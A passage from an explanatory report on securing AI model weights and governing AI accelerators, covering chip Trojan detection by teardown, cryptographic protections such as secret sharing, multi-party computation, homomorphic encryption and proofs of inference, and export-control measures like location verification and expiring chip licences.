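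The most thorough inspections destroy the chip. Researchers remove material until the transistors are accessible, photograph them with a scanning electron microscope and compare the images with the design files. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 test of this method on four chips, with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. The researchers could not add Trojans to finished chips, so one of them changed the design files. The others searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

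They found 37 of the 40 changes, missing three on the 28-nanometre chip, and had about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. Dorschel and colleagues give separate figures for the 24 changes that replaced one standard cell with another, and analyse the same images with a new method that compares the positions of the vertical connections in each cell.

| Chip | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found by the new method | False alarms with the new method |
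|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method found every replacement, but on the 65-nanometre chip it often mistook bright spots in the images for connections. An attacker could also choose replacements that are harder to see. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells in the 28-nanometre library that do different things but have the same pattern of connections. Most of these pairs are opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that swaps 0s and 1s.

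The researchers replaced two such cells in the design of a small processor, giving every program the highest level of access. They did not manufacture this version, and anyone who tested the access controls would soon notice the change. A Trojan that waited for a trigger would need many more changes. One defence is to leave the confusing cells out of the original design, which increased the area of the 28-nanometre processor by only 0.013 per cent. An attacker can still insert those cells, but they will no longer look like the cells they replace.

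These results carry over only partly to current accelerators. Flashbots puts the most advanced manufacturing at around 2 nanometres, many generations beyond the smallest chip in the test. Dorschel and colleagues expect smaller cells to be even harder to tell apart, though they examined only one 28-nanometre library. False alarms would also increase. At the 2023 rate of about one in 3,000 cells, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000.

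The chip's designer could use this method to check the foundry, but a customer who distrusts the designer could not, because the buyer of an accelerator does not normally have its design files. The test covered only the chips' lowest layers, so it provides little evidence about whether the method would detect altered wiring higher up. Dorschel and colleagues also mention subtler changes to the silicon's chemical make-up, which ordinary electron microscope images may not show.

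### How many units to take apart

Nobody can use a chip after this kind of inspection, so the defender has to take a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest. If a fraction *p* of the units is altered and the defender takes apart *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one altered unit is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1 per cent of the units are altered, as in the earlier inspection examples, 10 teardowns have a 9.6 per cent chance of finding one, and a 95 per cent chance requires about 300. At MIRI's assumed price of $4 million for a rack of 72 accelerators, destroying 300 accelerators would cost about $17 million. The operator of a large cluster could afford that if the accelerators can be sampled individually instead of by the rack.

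The formula assumes a large supply of units and a teardown that never misses. If each teardown of an altered unit finds the alteration with probability *d*, the chance of success falls to

1 − (1 − *pd*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Chance that a teardown finds the alteration | Success with 10 teardowns | Success with 300 teardowns | Teardowns needed for 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 9.6 per cent | 95 per cent | About 300 |
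| 50 per cent | 4.9 per cent | 78 per cent | About 600 |
| 10 per cent | 1.0 per cent | 26 per cent | About 3,000 |

The 2023 test missed half of the replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, which would correspond to the second row. That row may be too optimistic, because the formula assumes that misses happen by chance and that another teardown could catch what the last one missed. If the inspectors' method cannot detect a certain kind of change, it will miss that change every time. For example, the 1978 inspectors could have X-rayed the motors of a thousand typewriters without finding a battery-powered implant.

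The attacker also chooses *p*, the share of units altered. Changing the layout at the foundry affects every chip made from it, so a single good teardown could expose the operation. Altering one server in transit is much harder to catch by sampling. If a site has 100,000 accelerators and only one is altered, 300 teardowns have a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. A single altered machine may be enough to steal the weights, so sampling, like separate keys and enclosures, protects them less well than it protects a data centre's records.

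### Choosing units at random

A defender can make targeted attacks harder by deciding at random, after delivery, which machines will handle the weights. If 1,000 of the 100,000 accelerators are chosen, an attacker who altered 10 without knowing the selection has about a 10 per cent chance that at least one of them will handle the weights. Altering 1,000 would make success almost certain, but 300 teardowns that never miss an alteration would then have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered accelerator.

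Flashbots proposes a similar lottery for the whole supply chain. It would assign chips at random to inspectors and then to buyers, so a manufacturer could not send an altered chip to a particular customer or a friendly inspector. Other inspectors would recheck some of the approved chips. The organisers could also include faulty chips on purpose to catch inspectors who do not do their work.

This scheme depends on inspections that leave the chip intact. After a destructive inspection, it is hard to prove which chip the images came from, so a dishonest inspector could falsely accuse a manufacturer. Any lottery must also prevent the attacker from swapping units after the draw.

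### Designs that need less trust

Two devices from rival suppliers can check each other, so that an attacker would have to compromise both suppliers. For example, a server could release a key only if two security chips of different makes both accept an attestation. Two devices could also encrypt data leaving the server, one after the other with separate keys, so that a backdoor in one would not expose the contents.

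This is less useful for accelerators. Comparing the results of two accelerators can expose a wrong result but does not keep the weights secret. Running everything twice also halves computing capacity, and different makes may round numbers differently, which complicates the comparison. Rival companies may also share a weak point, because many use the same few suppliers of design software, and Rekhi and colleagues note that most chip companies rely on outside foundries.

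**A trusted base layer.** Many modern processors consist of several smaller chips, called chiplets, on a shared base layer that connects them. This layer is called an interposer, but it is unrelated to the attack device of the same name. In *2.5D Root of Trust*, Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) review their own proposals for building security checks into the base layer. Every message between chiplets must pass through this layer, where circuits check which chiplet sent a request and block it if that chiplet may not access the requested part of memory. An untrusted chiplet cannot impersonate another because the base layer assigns the identities.

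The base layer can use older 65- or 90-nanometre technology, so a state could make it in a trusted domestic factory even if the advanced chiplets come from abroad. In the 2023 test, inspectors also found every change on chips made with these two technologies. The runtime checks slowed a 64-core processor by about 4 per cent on average, and slowed programs with heavy memory traffic by more. An accelerator moves far more data, so its slowdown could be larger.

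A base layer limits what an altered chiplet can do to the others, but it cannot monitor what happens inside that chiplet. A compute chiplet needs access to the weights, so an altered one could hide them in messages it is allowed to send or leak them through a side channel.

**Open designs.** If a chip's design is public, outsiders can check it for backdoors, including any the designer added. They still have to confirm that the finished chip matches the design. Flashbots explains that this is difficult because publishing the full layout would reveal the foundry's cell libraries, which foundries keep secret. Projects such as OpenTitan, a root-of-trust design, therefore publish much of their design but not the final layout.

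Flashbots suggests that several independent inspectors could examine the secret files and confirm that they match the public design. The foundry would have to agree, and if it chose the inspectors, customers would have less reason to trust them. The most advanced manufacturing process with an openly available library has features of 130 nanometres. A chip made with that process can cost 20 times as much as the same chip made at 28 nanometres, and may be five to ten times worse in speed or power use. These drawbacks rule out a competitive accelerator but may be acceptable for a small security chip that holds keys and checks what the accelerator runs.

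## Cryptography that does not trust the attacked machine

An inspection can miss an altered chip, and a state that owns a building can take apart any chip in it. Even so, the attacker can't read data encrypted under a key that was never in the machine. The hardware contains only the ciphertext, so the attacker can get only that and its length, even with a laboratory.

Encrypted data is harder to protect once the machine has to compute with it. Ordinary software has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, and the methods that avoid this are slow.

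### Keys that stay with the owner

Storing encrypted backups abroad and keeping the keys at home costs very little, since server processors have built-in circuits for AES.

To run the model at a foreign site, the owner has to send the key. They can check the machine's attestation, release the key for a single session, and have the machine erase it at the end. Erasing the key protects it from an attacker who takes over the machine later, but an attacker who controls the machine while the session is running can copy the key or the weights and keep them after the session ends.

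An attacker who has obtained only the key could still steal a drive with the encrypted file later. The owner can guard against this by encrypting the weights again at home with a new key, sending the new file and deleting the old one. Sending a terabyte takes about 13 minutes over a link of 10 gigabits per second.

### Recorded traffic and future quantum computers

Two sites can agree on a key even if an attacker is tapping the line between them. In the classic method, Diffie–Hellman key exchange, both use a public prime, such as 23, and a public base, such as 5. One site chooses a secret number, say 6, and sends the remainder of 5<sup>6</sup> divided by 23, which is 8. The other chooses 15 and sends the remainder for 5<sup>15</sup>, which is 19. The first site then raises 19 to the power of 6, and the second raises 8 to the power of 15. When they divide by 23, both get a remainder of 2,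 which is their shared key.

The eavesdropper has seen 8 and 19 and needs one of the secret exponents. With numbers hundreds of digits long, no ordinary computer can find it. A large enough quantum computer could, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody has publicly built such a machine, but an intelligence agency can record the key exchange and the encrypted weights now and decrypt the weights later if it gets one.

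How much this matters depends on how long the data stays valuable. If a quantum computer that can break the encryption arrives in ten years, the recorded weights of today's chatbot may be worth little, but research secrets or a model that can help design weapons could still be worth decrypting. The owner cannot take back a recording, so the protection has to be in place before the data is sent.

ML-KEM, a key exchange method that NIST standardized in 2024, relies on the difficulty of a different problem, recovering a secret from many equations with small random errors. No efficient quantum method for solving this problem is publicly known. Researchers have spent fewer years trying to break it than Diffie–Hellman, so cautious designers derive the session key from both methods, and an attacker has to break both. This adds a few kilobytes of messages, which is negligible beside a terabyte of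 weights.

The cipher itself needs less attention. The best general quantum search would cut the search for a 256-bit key from 2<sup>256</sup> steps to about 2<sup>128</sup>. At 10<sup>20</sup> steps per second, that would still take about 100 billion years.

Sites that already exchange drives by courier can avoid the key exchange altogether, because the courier can also carry keys. The danger is that someone who later seizes a site finds the key and decrypts years of recorded traffic. The sites can prevent this by replacing the key every day with the output of a one-way function,

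*K*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *H*(*K<sub>t</sub>*)

and erasing the old one. An attacker who captures today's key can calculate tomorrow's, but not yesterday's.

### Two encryptors on every link

The SL5 draft lets its isolated network extend over several sites. At every connection between them, Thiergart and colleagues require at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other. They take this from the NSA's "Rule of Two". If the first device uses key *K*<sub>1</sub> and the second *K*<sub>2</sub>, the line carries

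*C* = *E*<sub>2</sub>(*K*<sub>2</sub>, *E*<sub>1</sub>(*K*<sub>1</sub>, *P*))

An attacker who breaks the outer encryptor gets only the ciphertext produced by the inner one. If each product has a 5 per cent chance of containing a flaw the attacker can use, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both have one is 0.25 per cent. But the two encryptors, like other rival products, may share a weak point, such as the same software library.

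The pair works less well against a malicious inner device, which sees the plaintext. That device could vary the size or timing of its packets to leak data, and the outer device might pass the pattern on. Neither device helps if the attacker seizes one of the sites, where the data arrives in readable form.

The draft requires FIPS 140-3 Level 3 for the encryptors, which gives only limited protection against an expert who has the device. It recommends the NSA's own certified encryptors if the government will provide them. Encrypted traffic from the systems that handle weights must also run through physically protected cable ducts when it leaves the secure rooms. Thiergart and colleagues still list it as an open question whether any long-distance link can withstand a state. For now, they forbid direct network connections between the enclaves that hold weights.

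### Splitting a key among five sites

An attacker can steal a key stored at one site by compromising that site alone. Secret sharing divides the key among several sites so that any three of five, for example, can rebuild it. In Adi Shamir's 1979 method, the owner picks a random quadratic polynomial whose value at 0 is the secret, and gives each site one point on it. All calculations use remainders after division by a prime.

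Take the prime 101 and the secret 42, and suppose the random polynomial is

*f*(*x*) = 42 + 17*x* + 5*x*<sup>2</sup>

| Site | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 64 | 96 | 37 | 89 | 50 |

Three points determine a quadratic curve. Sites 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret with

*f*(0) = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3) = 192 − 288 + 37 = −59

which is 42 after adding 101. Other groups of three use different coefficients and get the same result.

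An attacker who holds sites 1 and 2 can put 64 and 96 into this formula and learn that the secret is the third site's share plus 5. But that share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and so is the secret. Two shares therefore reveal nothing about the secret, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power, quantum or otherwise. If the attacker destroys both shares, the other three sites can still rebuild the key.

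With a third site, the attacker has the whole key, so the owner loses secrecy. The owner also loses access unless they have another copy, because the two remaining shares aren't enough to rebuild the key.

A patient state could compromise one site a year until it had enough shares to recover the key. To prevent this, the owner can periodically add a new random polynomial whose value at 0 is zero. This changes every share but not the key, and old shares cannot be combined with new ones to recover it. The sites must erase their old shares after each change. The five sites should also have different administrators, software and governments, so that no single password or court order gives an attacker access to three of them, which is enough to recover the key.

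Splitting the storage key among five sites does not protect a model while it runs. Three sites send their shares to a server, which rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights. An attacker who controls that server can then copy the weights without entering any of the five sites. To keep the weights secret from this attacker, the servers would have to run the model without ever combining the shares.

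### Computing on shares

In secure multi-party computation, several servers each hold random-looking shares of the weights and the user's input, and each computes a share of the answer. The masking described earlier does this inside one chip, but here the shares are on different machines, which can be in different countries.

Addition is easy. If two servers hold shares that add up to 7 and shares that add up to 5, each adds its own two numbers, and the results add up to 12. Multiplication requires the servers to communicate. One common method uses three helper numbers, *a*, *b* and *c* = *ab*, which the servers also hold only as shares. To multiply a weight *x* by an input *y*, they reveal to each other the differences *d* = *x* − *a* and *e* = *y* − *b*, and use

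*xy* = *c* + *db* + *ea* + *de*

With *x* = 7, *y* = 5, *a* = 3 and *b* = 9, the differences are 4 and −4, and the formula gives 27 + 36 − 12 − 16 = 35. The differences reveal nothing about 7 and 5, because *a* and *b* are random and the servers use them only once. Each server can calculate its share of every term by itself.

The servers learn the size of the model and the input but not their contents, and the user receives the answer. A state that seizes one of the two servers gets only random numbers, but a state that seizes both gets the weights. Whoever prepares the helper numbers must not give them to either server.

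Many fast systems also assume that both servers follow the protocol, even if they try to learn from what they see. *FuseFSS* (2026), which runs one GPU for each of two parties, proves its security under this assumption. A state that controls a server could make it send false messages. Some protocols withstand this, but they are slower.

Communication accounts for much of the overhead, as *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) points out. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) collects measurements from earlier systems. One took about five minutes to produce a token with a 7-billion-parameter model, and another took about eight minutes on ordinary processors. Two systems exchanged around 60 and 285 gigabytes. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that an unencrypted serving program takes 37 milliseconds per token on one GPU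 with a model more than four times as large, which is about 8,000 times as fast as the five-minute system. The gap may have narrowed, since the slow figures come from older work.

Distance adds to the delay. *FuseFSS* models a long-distance link with 400 megabytes per second and a delay of 4 milliseconds, about the time light takes to travel through 800 kilometres of fibre. Servers 6,000 kilometres apart would wait about 30 milliseconds for each message, so distance alone would add half a minute to a calculation with 1,000 rounds of messages. The servers also exchange too much data for a strict limit on outgoing traffic to be practical. At 25,000 bits per second, the limit calculated earlier for a terabyte of weights, 60 gigabytes would take more than seven months to send.

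### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption needs only one server. The user encrypts the input, the server calculates with the ciphertext, and the user decrypts the result.

A toy scheme for single bits shows how this is possible. The secret key is an odd number, say 1,001. To encrypt a bit, the user takes a random multiple of the key and adds a small random number that is even for 0 and odd for 1. The ciphertext 5,012 is 5 × 1,001 + 7, so it encrypts 1. The ciphertext 8,013 is 8 × 1,001 + 5, so it also encrypts 1. The server multiplies the two ciphertexts, without knowing the key or the bits, and gets 40,161,156. The user divides this by 1,001 and gets a remainder of 35, which is odd, so the result is 1, the correct answer for 1 × 1.

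The small number is called noise, and it has grown from 7 and 5 to 35. After a few more multiplications it would exceed 1,001, and the user would decrypt a wrong result. Real schemes therefore refresh the ciphertext regularly in a computationally intensive step called bootstrapping.

Papers on running language models under homomorphic encryption mostly use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into each ciphertext and calculates with them approximately. CKKS can only add, multiply and rearrange the numbers. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the model's other functions with polynomials that are accurate over a limited range of inputs. The ranges were chosen from sample texts, so an unusual prompt could produce values outside them.

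In September 2026, their system took 366 seconds on one H100 to run the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a 128-token input, compared with 1,652 seconds for an older method on the same hardware. By November, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had reported times of 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight for the same model and input length. Its fastest result was 21.6 seconds, on eight RTX PRO 6000 cards. You and colleagues used GPUs, which anyone can buy, while other groups have designed special chips for the basic operations.

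An ordinary H100 could do this work in about 5 milliseconds, the time it needs to read the 16 gigabytes of weights from its memory. By this estimate, homomorphic encryption is still about 20,000 times slower. The measured times also cover only prompt processing, and each further word of the answer needs another pass. *Cachemir* (2026) aims to reduce the computation for these passes by storing and reusing encrypted intermediate results.

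These systems hide the prompt and the answer from the server, but not the weights. In the design by Fan and colleagues, the server holds the weights in plaintext. This suits a hospital that wants to hide patient records from a cloud company, but it doesn't help an AI company protect its model at a foreign site.

The company could also encrypt the weights and keep the key on its own premises. Every multiplication would then involve two ciphertexts, which is slower, and the weights would take up far more space. With the settings in *Cachemir*, a ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers and can take up 29 megabytes, or nearly 900 bytes per number. At that size, the 8 billion weights of Llama 3 would grow from 16 gigabytes to as much as 7 terabytes. None of the three systems encrypts the weights.

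Homomorphic encryption doesn't force the server to calculate correctly either. A hostile server can run a different model or return the encrypted result of some other calculation. To check for this, the user can mix in test prompts with known answers, which the server cannot distinguish from the real ones.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* puts the overhead of trusted hardware at less than 7 per cent. This explains why AI companies are more likely to use TEEs, even though an interposer that costs under $1,000 can defeat them. Cryptography that slows computation by a factor of thousands is impractical for a frontier model with many users, though it might be acceptable for a small model that answers a few very sensitive questions.

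### Proofs of a correct result

A cryptographic proof lets a user check that a particular model produced an answer, without trusting the machine that ran it. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of weights, and then attaches a proof to each answer. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the user learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals.

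Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose a server claims that the product of two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, is *C*. The checker picks a random list of numbers *r* and compares

*A*(*Br*) with *Cr*

For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, this comparison takes about 50 million multiplications, while the full product takes about 69 billion. If the checker uses remainders after division by a 31-bit prime, a false *C* passes at most about once in two billion attempts. Proof systems also let the checker work without the tables. The server commits to all its numbers and then must answer questions about random combinations of them.

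Progress on these proofs has been fast. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, but newer systems cover thousands of tokens at once.

| System | Model | Covered by one run | Hardware | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | A100 | 803 seconds | Yes |
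| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds | No |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 16,384 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 398 seconds | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | H100 | 223 seconds | Yes |

All the figures in the table come from Solberg. His own system, Sable, takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to produce it. He puts the price at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. The proof is 135 megabytes, and a single processor core can check it in 19 seconds. Because Sable is not zero-knowledge, about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights. Solberg therefore recommends it only for models whose weights are already public.

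Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026. It can handle a larger model than Sable because Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. The commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

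Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve also accepts at most 1,024 tokens and does not hide the model's architecture. Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes might leak information about the weights. Solberg points out that, by default, a proof covers only the most likely next token. A proof also cannot show whether the provider cut an answer short.

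Both systems prove the calculations of a whole-number version of the model, because the rounding on normal accelerators is hard to prove. A provider that wants to prove its answers therefore has to serve the whole-number version. In Solberg's tests, that version of Qwen2.5 chose the same most likely token as the original in 86 per cent of cases.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this by proving random samples of the original calculation and allowing for rounding. As with random teardowns of accelerators, the odds depend on how much is false. If at least half of the work is, the chance that 105 samples all miss it is at most 2<sup>−105</sup> per attempt. Even over 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, the total chance of passing would be only about 2<sup>−41</sup>. But a provider that falsifies slightly less than half of the work, or of the tokens, may always pass. The system is meant to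 catch companies that secretly use a cheaper model. A state might want to change one line of code in a long answer, and Song says the system does not reliably catch such small changes. The prototype is also slow, taking 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

Methods that need less computation offer less protection. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to its intermediate results in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals a few of them on request. zkLLM took 388 seconds on the same test. But each answer to such a request contains some of the model's weights, so a user can collect more of them by asking repeatedly.

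Researchers also apply proofs to training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving a 512-token challenge takes 131 seconds for its largest model, which has 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving a trillion training tokens would take about 8,000 years on the same hardware, so it is only practical to prove samples.

None of these proofs hides the weights from the machine that generates the proof. That machine has to read the weights in plaintext, so an attacker who controls it can copy them and keep issuing valid proofs. A proof also does not show where the computation ran. Proofs are useful when the owner is worried that an altered chip will return false answers, because a wrong result fails the check regardless of who made the hardware.

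### Checking by recomputation

The owner can also repeat some of the work on a machine they trust and compare the results. This needs no new mathematics, and treaty monitors could check a sample of a data centre's work this way.

Recomputing an answer to check it takes less time than producing it, because a model writes one token at a time, while a checker who already has the text can process all the tokens together. Solberg's serving program took 1.3 seconds to read 4,096 tokens, but writing that many at 37 milliseconds each would take about two and a half minutes. The gap is smaller for a provider that serves many users at once, but a modest number of trusted accelerators could still check a much larger untrusted cluster.

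The results rarely match exactly. In the 16-bit number format that many models use, the numbers just above 2,048 are 2 apart. If an accelerator adds 1 to 2,048, it rounds the result back to 2,048, and adding another 1 changes nothing. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets 2,050. The order of such additions varies with the chip and even with the number of simultaneous users. A tiny difference in a sum can change one token, and then all the tokens after it.

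The checker can require exact arithmetic, as Sable does, or accept small differences, which gives an attacker some room to hide changes. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a related approach in which the provider commits to intermediate results, and reports an overhead of 0.97 per cent for the provider and 0.12 per cent for the checker.

As Song points out, a checker who recomputes an answer needs the weights, the full prompt in plaintext and the random seed. An outside customer of a private model has none of these. The owner of the weights has all three, but the checking machine is another place where an attacker could steal the weights, so it should be in the best-guarded building. A false answer may also do damage before the check is complete, unless the owner withholds every answer until then.

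| Method | Protects | Must stay out of the attacker's hands | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage and links | Secrecy of stored and travelling data | The key and every machine that decrypts | Very small |
| Two encryptors in series | The same, even if one product has a flaw | At least one of the two keys, and both sites | A second device at each end |
| Secret sharing, three of five | A stored key | At least three of the five shares | A few dozen bytes per site |
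| Multi-party computation | Weights and prompts during use | At least one of two servers, and the helper numbers | Minutes per token in older tests with 7 billion parameters |
| Homomorphic encryption | The prompt and the answer; the weights only if they are encrypted too | The user's key | About 20,000 times ordinary processing, with 8 billion parameters |
| Cryptographic proof | Correctness of the answer, not secrecy | The checker's computer | About 40 to 95 times ordinary processing |
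| Recomputation | Correctness of the answers checked, not secrecy | A trusted machine with the weights, prompt and seed | At most one more run for each answer checked |

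## Chips owned by the adversary: export controls and treaty verification

Recomputing a sample of a data centre's work exposes false answers only if the operator hands over a true record of what the machines did. That is hard to ensure when the operator is a state that owns the building, employs the staff and can take any chip to a laboratory. An exporting country may still want to keep accelerators out of certain other countries, and a state that has signed an agreement on AI wants to know whether its partner is complying.

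Safeguards for export controls and treaties can be designed to prevent forbidden use of chips or only to detect it. Prevention requires a restriction that the owner cannot remove, even with an ion beam. Detection requires evidence that the owner cannot forge or suppress, and somebody who will act on it.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

An exporter can check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance from the landmark is at most

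*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

where *t* is the time until the reply arrives and *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The division by 2 is there because the signal travels both ways.

| Reply arrives after | Maximum distance | Maximum distance if all signals travel through ordinary fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
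| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

Light travels about a third slower in glass than in a vacuum, but the exporter should use the middle column because a state could build radio links that carry signals at almost full speed.

Singapore and Guangzhou, for example, are about 2,600 kilometres apart. A chip in Guangzhou needs at least 17 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore, so a reply after 10 milliseconds rules Guangzhou out. A reply after 30 milliseconds doesn't show that the chip is in Guangzhou, since a chip in Malaysia on a slow network could take just as long. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far away.

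The chip also needs time to sign. If this takes 5 milliseconds, the maximum distance grows by 750 kilometres. The exporter can't safely subtract those 5 milliseconds, because an owner who found a faster way to sign could use the time saved to hide extra distance.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years. Using landmarks to locate chips is also harder to fool than GPS, because an attacker can imitate GPS signals.

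However, the reply shows only where the signing key is. A state that has extracted the key can put it in a cheap computer beside the landmark and run the accelerator anywhere. Reading the key with an ion beam would usually destroy the accelerator. A voltage glitch like the one that exposed the keys of AMD's server CPUs would be more useful, because the accelerator would still work afterwards.

### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's tracking software

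The U.S. Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking a condition for exporting advanced AI chips. An early text from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party required location verification within 180 days. Later drafts were more flexible. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists timed replies to a landmark as one option, alongside regular audits at the buyer's site and certificates from an American company that controls the chips. An August 2025 version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) allowed a year for the requirement to take effect.

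A House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate had included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill, without the administration's endorsement. By early December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the final defence bill, which both chambers still had to pass. Eastland reports that the Act calls for location tracking or inventory monitoring, so regular stocktaking might be enough to comply.

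NVIDIA already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that could serve this purpose. NVIDIA first presented it as an optional tool that customers install themselves to monitor their accelerators. A program on each server sends data to NVIDIA's cloud service, and NVIDIA uses attestation to confirm the accelerators' integrity. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that NVIDIA's tracking software estimates location partly from network delays.

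On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA made the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI accelerators) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 accelerators and that NVIDIA will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalties. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that attestation works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper, and that NVIDIA has not explained how it will establish the accelerators' location during government audits.

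These measures can hinder smugglers who buy through shell companies. They are weaker against a state, which can disconnect diverted chips from the internet or falsify the measurements of software on its own servers. The seller may notice that a chip has stopped reporting but cannot stop anyone from using it. Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia's software cannot disable an accelerator.

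Tracking chips' locations also doesn't detect customers who use them remotely. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that some Chinese companies rent NVIDIA chips in data centres abroad. These chips stay where they are supposed to be, so the exporter needs separate rules about who may use them.

### Licences that expire

A usage licence would let an exporter restrict a chip it can no longer reach. The exporter signs a digital permit for a limited amount of computation, and the chip slows down or stops when the permit runs out. Ansari describes a RAND proposal under which an unlicensed accelerator would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance, so its owner would need 100 of them to match one licensed accelerator.

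The most detailed design in Ansari's review, by Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks over the chip. Each block controls a piece of essential circuitry and checks the permit independently. For each permit, the block generates a new random number that the exporter has to include in the signature, so the owner cannot reuse an old permit. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

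The blocks contain only the exporter's public key, so an owner who opens the chip finds nothing that would help forge a permit and has to disable the checks instead. Editing thousands of blocks on every chip with an ion beam would be extremely slow. Voltage glitching may be faster, because the blocks all share a design and could react to a disturbance in the same way. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once designers add glitch detectors and side-channel protection.

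The exporter's signing key is a more attractive target. An attacker who steals it can issue permits for every chip, a class break. Splitting the key among several sites would help, but the system still has to issue permits regularly. If it fails or someone blocks the connection, law-abiding customers lose their computing capacity too.

NVIDIA opposes such controls, arguing that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way into its chips (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). The design of a licence check could be published for outsiders to review, but any mechanism that can stop a chip gives attackers another target.

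Governments that import chips also have a political objection, because the exporter could threaten to shut down their data centres during an unrelated dispute. Several governments could share the power to withhold permits, but Ansari knows of no detailed design for this.

Licences also would not affect the chips a state already owns. Ansari cites an estimate that controls of this kind would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and then another 4 years to reach enough of the world's chips.

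### Should chips resist states or only show tampering?

Ansari examines 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and distinguishes three classes of adversary. Companies that want to avoid rules or fees mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks. Well-funded groups outside government can also buy equipment for side-channel attacks and voltage glitching. States have laboratories that can edit circuits, probe internal wires and reconstruct a chip's whole design.

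For companies and other non-state groups, Ansari wants evasion to cost more than compliance. For states, Ansari considers it enough that tampering leaves traces inspectors can find, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s monitoring of nuclear material. Ansari argues in part that even a state cannot practically open thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari considers a backdoor added during design or manufacture more serious because it affects a whole production run.

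The argument about numbers is convincing for ion beams but less so for glitching. Preparing an AMD server for the $42 attack took almost four hours. If a similar attack worked on accelerators, and each server held eight of them, modifying 16,000 accelerators would take about 8,000 hours of work, or ten working days for a hundred technicians.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues set a higher standard for their flexHEG enclosures, which are meant to withstand attacks by states. Ansari reviews that proposal too and rates it as needing research. Such enclosures could also disable a state's accelerators if it openly leaves an agreement and evidence of tampering no longer deters it.

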